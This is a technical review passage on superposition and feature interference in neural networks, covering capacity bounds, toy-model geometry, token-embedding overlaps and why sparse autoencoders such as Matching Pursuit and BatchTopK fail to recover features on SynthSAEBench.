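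Li and colleagues calculate the width at which all N(N − 1)/2 pair detectors work, by two standards. The first is that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, and the second is that the probability of every output being correct goes to one. When ln k is much smaller than ln N, the widths are as follows.

| Standard | Threshold midway between one and two active | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
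| Expected errors go to zero | 16k ln N | 4k ln N |
| All outputs correct with high probability | 8k ln N | 2k ln N |

Getting everything right takes less width than making few errors on average, because the average counts a rare failure in proportion to the number of errors in it, while the all-correct standard counts it once. For single features, the two standards need the same width to leading order, because each decision uses its own reading.

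The differences are much smaller at realistic sizes. With 34 of 16,384 features active, the full formulas give 7,200 and 5,400 dimensions for the first row and 6,800 and 5,200 for the second. Detecting all the pairs therefore takes roughly two to three times the width that the corresponding formulas give for single features.

### Searching for the sparsest explanation

A dot-product readout treats every other feature as noise, but a decoder that considers all the features jointly can identify the others and subtract their contributions. For example, when the three arrows at 120° have feature values 2, 0.5 and 0, dot products followed by a ReLU give 1.75, 0 and 0, losing the second feature. But only one combination of at most two features with nonnegative values produces the activation (1.75, 0.43), so a search over such combinations recovers both values exactly.

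Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, shows that this works at scale. As Garg and colleagues recount, results from 2006 by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho imply that a width of order k log(N/k) is enough to recover every set of at most k feature values exactly. The decoder, called basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h. Computers can solve this minimisation efficiently, whereas trying every possible set of 34 features would be infeasible.

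The feature directions must meet a condition for this to work. Peng and colleagues use one half of it, the lower restricted isometry property. Write W for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. For some constant γ above zero, every vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries must satisfy

‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖.

The condition uses 2k because two different explanations of the same activation, each with at most k active features, differ by a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. W would have to send that difference to zero, which the condition forbids, so there is only one such explanation. The constant γ also controls sensitivity to noise, since two sparse explanations whose activations differ by η can differ in their feature values by at most η/γ. In exact arithmetic, 2k = 68 dimensions would make the explanation unique for random directions, but γ would be so close to zero that tiny disturbances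 could change the answer completely. Basis pursuit needs a stronger version of the condition that also limits ‖Wv‖ from above.

Random directions satisfy these conditions with high probability at a width of order k log(N/k). Low coherence also implies them, but only for small k. Shi and colleagues point out that the Welch bound limits guarantees based on coherence to order √D active features, while the restricted isometry property can hold for many more. The restricted isometry property applies to whole combinations of directions, whereas coherence is measured one pair at a time, so guarantees based on it have to assume the pairs combine in the worst possible way.

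In the worked example, k ln(N/k) is 210 and k² ln N is 11,200. Both need multiplying by constants to give a width, but the ratio of more than 50 shows how much more width a linear readout needs. A researcher can run basis pursuit, but a single layer of neurons can't, because it computes dot products. Several layers in sequence might approximate it.

### What the widths assume

The results use different decoders, and they also promise different things about different inputs.

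| Readout | Inputs covered | Error allowed | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot products with a threshold | Typical sets of k on-or-off features | A few wrong decisions, or a small chance of any | Order k log N |
| Fixed linear probes | Every set of k, values from −1 to 1 | Each reading within ε | Between order (k²/log k) log(N/k) and k² log N |
| Dot products with a threshold | Every set of k on-or-off features | No wrong decisions | The same, for fixed ε |
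| Basis pursuit | Every set of k, any values | None | Order k log(N/k) |

All of these results assume that the activation is an exact sum of feature directions, and the decoders need those directions as input. The average-case results also assume that which features are active is independent of how much their directions overlap. This may not hold for text, because features that occur together may also have related directions.

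Even a slight dependence would matter. If an absent feature's overlaps with the 34 active ones averaged 0.01 instead of zero, they would add 0.34 to its reading, more than the random noise of 0.21. A wider layer reduces the random noise but not this shift, unless the average overlap shrinks as well. The width a trained network needs therefore depends on how its overlaps relate to which features tend to be active together.

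## The overlaps that training produces, in toy models and language models

Training determines which features overlap and by how much. It pushes two features apart when their interference raises the loss, and can push them together when the interference lowers it. Researchers can measure the overlaps directly in toy models, where they know the features, but in language models they have to use substitutes, such as the vectors for individual tokens.

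### Which features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small autoencoders that compress N feature values into fewer than N dimensions and then try to restore them. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Σⱼ fⱼwⱼ and f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

so it reads each feature along the same vector that writes it. Training adjusts the biases bᵢ and the vectors wᵢ, which can have any length, to minimise the average of

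Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. A feature that the network learns ends up with a vector of length close to 1, and one that it ignores with a length close to 0.

One of these networks had five features and two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, it stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and did not store the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, no matter how sparse the data was.

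The loss on an input with a single active feature explains much of this. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first term falls when the network learns feature i. The second is the loss from interference, and it is zero for every feature whose overlap with feature i is negative or small enough for the bias to cancel. Negative overlaps therefore add to the loss only when two features are active together.

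The smallest example has two features in one dimension. Suppose each is active with probability p, the first has importance 1, and the second has a lower importance I. If the network ignores the second feature and always outputs its mean, the loss is I times that feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). If it instead stores the two in opposite directions with no bias, errors occur only when both are active, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing the dimension is better when

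p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The threshold is 57% for equally important features and 16% when the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. When p is 1% and the features are equally important, sharing produces about a hundredth of the loss of ignoring one of them, because the loss from sharing is proportional to p² and the loss from ignoring a feature is proportional to p.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks of this size for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. As these settings varied, the trained networks changed abruptly between not representing the second feature, representing both features in the one dimension, and representing only the second feature. These changes occurred roughly where the calculated losses cross.

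### Fractions of a dimension

In larger networks with equally important features, the vectors formed small geometric figures. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues assigned each feature a fraction of a dimension:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a fraction of 1, and overlap with other features lowers it. As Shi and colleagues note, the fractions of all the features can never add up to more than D.

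In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, each matching a particular figure.

| Figure | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature | Overlaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Both signs |

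A 30-dimensional network can hold many such figures in perpendicular blocks, and features in different blocks don't interfere. Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. They have the worst possible coherence, because the two directions in a pair have an absolute overlap of 1. The mathematics of packing minimises absolute overlaps, so it doesn't predict what a network with a ReLU learns when its features are never negative. Figures with positive overlaps, such as the pentagon, appear when features are sparser, and the network uses negative biases to remove the interference.

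Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regular geometry is partly specific to their toy model. It also depends on the features being alike. When one of the pentagon's five features was made about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so they trained each two-dimensional network several times and kept the best result.

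### Why the feature count grew only in proportion to width

Doubling the number of dimensions in these networks doubled the number of features they learned. Elhage and colleagues also cite the fact that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width. The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed.

The exponential count is based on a fixed maximum overlap between any two directions and doesn't account for how many features are active. In the toy networks, each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so about pN of the N stored features are active at once. If active features have value 1, the noise on one reading is about √(pN/D). A network twice as wide can therefore store twice as many features with the same noise, but no more unless each feature is active less often.

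If SynthSAEBench had a million features, each still active about 0.2% of the time, about 2,000 would be active at once. In 768 dimensions, the noise would be 1.6 times the signal, even though random feature directions would have a mean max overlap of only 0.18.

The number of features can grow exponentially only if the number active at once stays nearly constant, so each feature must become rarer as more are added. This may be realistic for language, since a passage can mention only a limited number of things, however many concepts the model represents. But it is an assumption about the data that doesn't follow from the geometry of the layer.

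### Loss that falls as one over width

Liu and colleagues studied almost the same autoencoder, but kept the average number of active features at 1 and controlled how many features the network stored. Their main experiments used 1,000 features and six widths from 10 to 100. Active features took random values between 0 and 2. Feature i was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, where α ranged from 0 (all features equally common) to 2 (a few features far more common than the rest).

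They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With strong decay, only about D features had vectors of substantial length, and these vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other. Negative decay instead pushed every vector towards length 1, so the network stored all 1,000 features.

When the network stored only about D features, the loss came almost entirely from the ignored ones. It was close to the sum of the ignored features' probabilities multiplied by 4/3, the average squared value of an active feature. For α above 1, that sum falls as 1/D^(α−1). At α = 1.5, doubling the width reduced the loss by only about 30%.

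When the network stored every feature, the loss fell roughly as 1/D, where D is the network's width, as long as feature frequencies weren't too skewed. Larger networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024 gave similar results. The fitted exponents on 1/D were 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

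Liu and colleagues attribute the 1/D law to the size of the overlaps. An active feature shifts another feature's reading in proportion to their overlap, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which averages about 1/D. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network removes most of the raw interference. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, unfiltered dot products would give a total squared error of about 13, ten times the error of outputting zero for every feature.

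The biases can account for the rest. Suppose every overlap has size 1/√D and one feature is active with a value of at most 2. A bias of −2/√D then removes all the interference, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature by 2/√D, which adds a squared error of 4/D. The bias replaces many small errors on absent features with one error on the active feature, whose square also scales as 1/D. Slightly longer vectors can make up for part of the loss, and in the trained networks the vectors for more common features did have lengths above 1.

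The loss was also roughly proportional to k, the average number of active features. This matches the interference variance of k/D for random directions, although the experiments varied k only between 1 and about 7.5.

### More even than random

In the networks that stored everything, vector lengths fell into two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below. Liu and colleagues call features in the longer group strongly represented. There were about D²/2 of them, close to the limit of D(D + 1)/2 for an equiangular tight frame. At the two largest widths, 63 and 100, D²/2 exceeds the total of 1,000 features, so only the four smaller widths test this limit. The larger networks also followed this limit.

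The mean squared overlap among these features was close to 1/D, as it would be for random directions. The variance of the squared overlaps is more informative because it is about 2/D² for random directions but zero for an equiangular tight frame. In the trained networks, the variance was mostly well below the random value, and it was close to zero when all features were about equally common. Training can therefore make the overlaps much more even than those of random directions, at least in layers of up to 100 dimensions and for independent features.

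With skewed frequencies, the overlaps became less even, and the loss fell faster than 1/D. Liu and colleagues suggest a simplified explanation in which the D²/2 most common features contribute almost no loss and the rest interfere badly with each other. The loss is then proportional to the total probability of the rest:

Σ pᵢ over i > D²/2, which scales as 1/D^(2(α−1)).

This exponent exceeds 1 when α is above 1.5, and it roughly matched the measurements. But in a repeat of the experiment with widths from 50 to 150, where D²/2 is always larger than the number of features, the exponent still rose with α, though less steeply. No features should have been left over in that case, so the explanation is incomplete. Overlaps probably decrease gradually as feature frequency increases, without a sharp division at D²/2.

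### The comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families of language models. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. Every row had nonzero length, and the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens while the models have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens must be in superposition in this sense. The squared overlaps between tokens followed the 1/D trend only roughly, and the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

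They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/D^a + constant,

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant stands for the part of the loss that no increase in width removes, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent was a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. Token frequencies followed a power law with α near 1, which is in the range where the toy model's loss falls as 1/D.

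Shi and colleagues object that these measurements don't identify what causes the loss to fall. The overlaps alone can't identify the cause, because a random output matrix would also have mean squared overlaps of 1/D, and a model could therefore pass this test before any training.

The exponent is better evidence, but larger models differ in more than width. The number of parameters grew roughly as D^2.5 in these families, so the wider models were usually deeper too. For the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues obtained a width exponent of 0.88 by multiplying the known exponent for parameter count, 0.35, by 2.52. Any theory that explains the 0.35 would therefore also explain the 0.88, whether or not it involves superposition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should depend on depth, and suggest that well-designed models balance this part with the part that depends on width,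 so that both shrink at a similar rate.

Other mechanisms also predict a loss proportional to 1/D. Liu and colleagues mention one in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, and averaging reduces the error. They consider it less relevant to language models because it assumes a network with more parameters than it needs. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. A natural first test would vary width while holding depth and data fixed.

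### When overlap helps

The toy features so far were active independently of each other, unlike words in a text. Elhage and colleagues tested a simple kind of correlation, using bundles of features that are always active together. The networks tended to make the features within a bundle perpendicular. With two bundles of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each bundle were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were mostly between bundles. This reduces interference, because features that are often active together would otherwise interfere most often. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions.

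When there wasn't enough room to make correlated features perpendicular, the networks placed them side by side, with large positive overlaps. Prieto and colleagues show that this arrangement can be useful in its own right. In an extreme case, two features always have the same value f and share a vector of length 0.71. The activation has length 1.41f, and its dot product with the shared vector is f, the correct value for both features. Half of that value comes from the feature being read and half from interference by the other.

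This arrangement also uses smaller weights, because the squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1, compared with 2 if each feature had its own direction of length 1. More generally, a network representing N features in D dimensions needs a total squared length of about N if it filters out interference, but only D if it projects the data onto its D main directions of variation. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours the projection if the features are correlated enough for it to work.

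Prieto and colleagues tested this by training a network with the same design as the original toy models on their Wikipedia word lists. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or proper names, formed visible clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

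A network can rely on overlap between related words, as one did with "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the network's output for "Beatles" explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, because other words in the passage contributed to that output. This context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false output.

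Both uses of overlap can occur in the same network. In one 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, meaning that it explained at least half of each word's variance. Another 4,073 words could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder. The total is about 5.7 recoverable words per dimension, but apparently more than half of the vocabulary could not be recovered with either decoder.

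The two sets of experiments differ mainly in how well one feature predicts another. In the bundles, features switched on together but took unrelated values, so knowing one value didn't help to restore the others. In text, a word is either present or absent, and a passage that mentions several band members probably contains the band's name too. Prieto and colleagues make the related point that the variance in text is concentrated in a few strong patterns of co-occurrence, which a narrow layer can capture, while the variance in the bundled features wasn't concentrated in this way.

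The sum of squared overlaps can therefore greatly overstate the error for correlated features. The error depends on whether interference on a feature tends to occur when that feature is present. The noise formula √(k/D) assumes random directions, which have no such tendency, so it can overestimate the error in a trained network. It can also underestimate the error on unusual inputs, such as a passage about 1960s pop music that never mentions the Beatles.

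Vectors can also overlap for reasons unrelated to storing many features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, and its vectors for the cities contained their map coordinates. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen, explaining 98% of the variance. When they removed everything except the coordinates from the vectors, the network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. The vectors for nearby cities overlap in such a network because the cities have similar longitudes and latitudes, and those two features need not interfere with each other.

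### Separating blocks of features

Pairwise overlaps are hard to interpret when there are thousands of features, so *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) looks for whole groups of interfering features. It distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because their relationship matters, as with the days of the week.

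Their main tool is the frame operator,

F = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ,

a D-by-D matrix that records how much total squared projection the features have in each direction. Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. F has an eigenvalue of 1.5 throughout the plane and 2 along the line, which are the numbers of features per dimension in the two groups. Unlike a table of overlaps, F stays the same when someone reorders the features, so the groups are visible even if nobody knows in advance which features belong together.

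Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the fractions of a dimension, Cᵢ, add up to exactly D, each feature lies entirely within one eigenspace of F, a subspace in which F has a single eigenvalue. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, and those within the same eigenspace form a tight frame. This result covers all the figures in the original toy models. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512, the fractions added up to nearly D.

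That total is good evidence of organised features in the wider networks, but weak evidence in the narrowest ones. If all 1,024 features had random directions of length 1, the fractions would add up to about 15.8 at a width of 16, which is 99% of the maximum. At a width of 512, they would add up to only 342, or 67%. Under the theorem, all the features could also form one large tight frame, in which case F would have a single eigenvalue and couldn't separate any groups.

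The shape of a group of features isn't enough to determine why they interfere. Three unrelated features can form the same triangle as "rock", "paper" and "scissors", and in the original toy models they often did. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the features behave in the data, and Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches which features are active together. Ivanov and colleagues verified only in toy models that the fractions nearly reach their maximum, so their complete description may not carry over to language models.

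### Token embeddings in 45 language models

Guha estimated a tolerance for each of 45 models, including Llama 2 7B, as the mean overlap between token embeddings plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two classes, 14 with tolerances above 0.2 and 31 with tolerances below 0.1.

Most models in the high class were small and used the same matrix for input and output tokens. Guha concludes that they don't use superposition in their embeddings because their average overlap was well above zero. But the average can also be positive because all the embeddings share a common component. A readout perpendicular to that component ignores it, as in the construction by Garg and colleagues, where features remain readable even though the directions used to write them have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the average embedding before measuring overlaps would help show whether the remaining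 parts are nearly perpendicular.

In the low class, wider models tended to have lower thresholds. Guha interprets this as a sign that larger models have tighter orthogonality at the expense of storing as many features as possible, but notes that the cause is unclear and that few of the models are very wide. Random vectors show the same trend, because the standard deviation of their overlaps is 1/√D, so their threshold is 2/√D. The table compares some of the models with this baseline.

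| Model | Width D | Measured threshold | Random vectors, 2/√D | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 2,048 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

Wider models have more overlap relative to random vectors of the same dimension. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the ratio of the model's threshold to the random-vector threshold rises from 1.8 to 3.1, and the largest model has a higher threshold than the 70B model despite being twice as wide. Random vectors would have that threshold in only about 1,700 dimensions. The extra overlap could come from related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", or from a small component that all tokens share. Either way, the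 fall in the thresholds is not evidence that training pushes larger models toward tighter orthogonality.

### A capacity formula that isn't an upper limit

Guha also used gradient descent to find out how far deliberate arrangement can reduce the largest overlap. The experiments started with up to 32,000 random vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions and minimised the sum of all overlaps raised to a power between 40 and 60, so that the largest ones dominated. The resulting coherence e closely followed

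e = √(1.293 ln(N/D) / D), or equivalently N = D exp(De²/1.293).

The logarithm in this formula contains N/D where the formula for random vectors has N, which makes sense because D vectors can all be perpendicular in D dimensions. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this formula gives a coherence of 0.026, compared with about 0.09 for random vectors. Gradient descent can therefore make the largest overlaps much smaller than in a random start at realistic widths, if that is its only goal.

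Guha treats the formula as an upper limit on how many nearly perpendicular directions a model has, and applies a version with more fitted constants to each model's threshold. For Llama 2 7B this gives about 40 million directions. But the formula describes what one optimisation method achieved, and other arrangements fit more directions. At a width of 4,096 and a coherence of 1/64, the formula gives about 9,000 directions, while the Kerdock construction provides 8.4 million.

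The estimates for individual models also extend the fit far beyond the 32,000 vectors that the experiments covered, and they treat the threshold as a maximum although some pairs of tokens exceed it. They are extremely sensitive to the threshold. At a width of 8,192, raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million directions to 200 trillion. Guha recommends using the estimates only to compare models, but even a comparison would mostly reflect small differences in how much related tokens overlap.

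### Overlaps between autoencoder directions

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions should be closer to a model's features than its tokens are. Prieto and colleagues point out that earlier SAE studies of language models found clusters of related features, as they would expect from their own experiments. Published measurements of the overlaps are less common. In the OrtSAE experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the features of an ordinary SAE had an average similarity of 0.354 to their closest neighbours.

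Crowding can't explain a value that high. At the model's width of 2,304, it would take more than 10⁶⁰ random directions to produce neighbours that close, and the SAE had only 65,536 latents. The close neighbours must mostly come from how the SAE represents related features.

OrtSAE's penalty removed about two-thirds of the similarity between decoder directions with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Two SAEs can therefore describe the same activations about equally well with very different overlaps, so we can't tell from decoder directions alone how much a language model's features overlap.

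## How interference limits what sparse autoencoders recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn the feature directions and then detect which features are active on each input. Overlap between directions makes both tasks harder, but experiments on artificial data, where the features are known, suggest that interference is often not the main reason SAEs fail.

### Where overlap enters an SAE

Interference first appears in the encoder, because each latent takes a dot product with the whole activation. Activations in SynthSAEBench have an average length of 28 in 768 dimensions, so projecting one onto the direction of an absent feature typically gives a value of magnitude 28/√768, or about 1, instead of 0. Active features, by comparison, mostly have values between 4 and 5.

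A latent's threshold has to separate its feature's activations from interference, which is harder when some activations are weak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by making the strength of each feature vary more from one input to the next. Every SAE design then detected features less accurately, but the decoder directions matched the true features better, probably because very strong activations make a direction stand out.

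The training loss adds another problem because it rewards accurate reconstruction even when the wrong latents produce it. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0), "happy" lies along (0.5, 0.87), and both have value 1. The activation is then (1.5, 0.87), which is 1.73 times the unit vector midway between the two feature directions. If a third feature lies along that midway direction, its latent alone can reconstruct the activation perfectly, even though the third feature is absent and the latents for "cat" and "happy" are off.

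### Known features and how to score them

The most common of the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench is active on about 40% of inputs, and the rarest on 0.05%. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together. The benchmark also adds weak correlations across all the features.

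Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because language models probably also have more features than their SAEs have latents. The 4,096 most common features supply about 25 of the 34 that are active on an average input. Each SAE trains on 200 million activations, and two scores then compare it with the true features:

- **Recovery (MCC).** An algorithm pairs decoder directions with true feature directions, one to one, to make the total absolute cosine similarity as large as possible. The score is the average similarity of the pairs. A perfect SAE scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.15.
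- **Detection (F1).** Each latent serves as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

The table gives Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results for SAEs with 25 active latents on average. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, and the standard SAE uses the original penalty on activity.

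| SAE | Detection (F1) | Recovery (MCC) | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Standard | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The design and training of an SAE strongly affect its detection score at a fixed level of interference. All five designs were trained on the same kind of activations, with the same overlaps, yet their scores range from 0.45 to 0.88. The standard deviations across repeated runs were all below 0.01, so most of these differences are far too large to be chance.

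### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well and detects badly

A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It starts with the activation as the remainder r, finds the decoder direction v with the largest dot product with r, and subtracts that direction's contribution:

r ← r − (v·r)v.

It then repeats the process on what is left, 25 times in these experiments. This ought to help with interference, because subtracting a strong feature removes most of its effect on the other readings. An ordinary encoder can't make this correction because it computes all its dot products from the original activation.

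Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had the worst detection score, and a rough calculation shows how both can be true. The nine or so active features outside the most common 4,096 carry about 23% of the variance, so an SAE that perfectly reproduced only the common features would explain about 77%. Matching Pursuit explains 84%, so it must be using some latents to approximate features that it doesn't track.

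The version in these experiments also has no rule for stopping early. If an input contains only 15 features that the SAE tracks, this version still makes 25 selections, and the extra ones fit whatever is left of the input.

### Changing the width with the features fixed

To vary interference directly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the hidden dimension between 1,536 and 256 while keeping the same 16,384 features and their frequencies. If the feature directions are random, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.11 at a width of 1,536 and 0.26 at 256. With 34 equally strong features active, the same reduction in width raises the typical noise in reading one feature from 15% to 36% of the signal.

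As the layers got narrower, the variance explained fell for every design except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit explained more variance, but its recovery and detection scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it overfits the overlaps, using them to improve reconstruction without learning the features. They suggest this may be why SAEs with simple encoders are so hard to beat.

The geometry supports this explanation. Out of 4,096 random directions, the one closest to an arbitrary vector accounts for about 5.6% of the vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about 1% in 1,536 dimensions. In a narrow layer, a method that picks the best direction at each step can therefore reconstruct much of an activation from latents unrelated to its features.

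The experiment changed two other things along with the overlap. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, so the number of latents per dimension rose from 2.7 to 16 as the width fell. The SAEs for narrower layers also trained on fewer activations, roughly 100 million at 256 dimensions compared with 300 million at 1,536. Shorter training could account for part of the decline in narrow layers, but it can't easily explain why Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better.

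### Supervised probes on the same activations

Despite interference, activations can retain enough information for a linear detector to identify which common features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using 2 million activations labelled with the true features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968), compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

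A probe and an SAE latent's detector both take a dot product, add a bias and apply a threshold, so an SAE encoder with suitable weights could match the probes' detection score. If the features were independent and equally strong, the √(k/D) law implies that the simplest choice of weights, the true feature directions, would give an F1 of roughly 0.93 with well-chosen thresholds. The probes can improve on this by tilting their weights away from directions that interfere.

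The comparison favours the probes, which had labels and a threshold tuned for each feature. That advantage helps separate what can be detected in the activations from what unsupervised training finds. For common features at this level of overlap, SAE training is the main bottleneck, though the width experiment suggests that interference may contribute to the training failures. The probes didn't cover the 12,288 rarer features, which are harder to detect because a rare feature needs a stricter threshold to keep false detections from outnumbering true ones.

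### Failures that need no interference

SAEs can also learn the wrong directions when the true features are exactly perpendicular. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe how this happens when an SAE has too few latents and the features are correlated. They call the effect hedging because one latent partly covers several features.

Their simplest case has two perpendicular features and a single latent. Suppose the first feature is active alone on 30% of inputs, both are active on 10%, and each active feature has value 1. If the latent points along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.10, all from missing the second feature. Tilting the latent 17° towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.07. The tilt makes the reconstruction slightly wrong when the first feature is active alone, but it reduces the error by more when both are active.

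If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for the first instead includes a negative component of the second. A strong sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between positively correlated features, but it didn't help with negatively correlated features or with parent and child features. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned correlated features correctly.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in SAEs trained on a language model by adding 64 latents to each and continuing training. If the old latents had included components of features that lacked their own latents, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. This happened most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some hedging remained even with 65,536.

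Absorption, as when the "elephant" latent fired in place of the "starts with E" latent, has a different cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. It learned all four perfectly when they were independent. When one feature (the child) could be active only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent learned to write both directions, and the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present.

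The sparsity penalty rewards combining features that occur together into one latent. An SAE can perfectly reconstruct two perpendicular features of strength 1 with either two latents that have a total activity of 2 or one latent along the midway direction with an activity of 1.41. The same pattern occurred in every language-model SAE tested. In one, a latent for "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short". The latent for "short" contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

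Adding latents to an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their inner groups act as small SAEs and therefore hedge. In the hedging study, giving each inner group about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores on Gemma-2-2B.

An incorrect sparsity level also makes latents mix correlated features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. When the SAE could use only five latents per input, the mixed directions it learned gave a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true feature directions. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves for a simple case that when too few latents can be active, training moves away from the true directions even if it starts from them. Allowing too many active latents did less damage, because many latents still learned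 the right feature. An SAE that started with too many could also recover when the researchers lowered the number, but one that started with too few never fully recovered when they raised it.

SynthSAEBench combines all of these causes. Lowering the number of active latents from 25 to 20 raised the BatchTopK detection score from 0.73 to 0.82, although the overlaps between features stayed the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption, which leaves fewer latents active than there are features to represent. Varying the strength of the random correlations had smaller effects than changing the width. They suspect that interference and hierarchy overshadow these correlations.

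### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

An SAE encoder applies one learned function to every activation instead of searching for the best sparse explanation of each. Statisticians call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal explanation for each activation.

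O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the usual encoder isn't flexible enough. Their argument considers a linear map followed by a ReLU, with more features than dimensions and at least two features active at once:

1. When feature j is active alone, latent j must read its value exactly. Every other latent must read zero or below, so that the ReLU switches it off.
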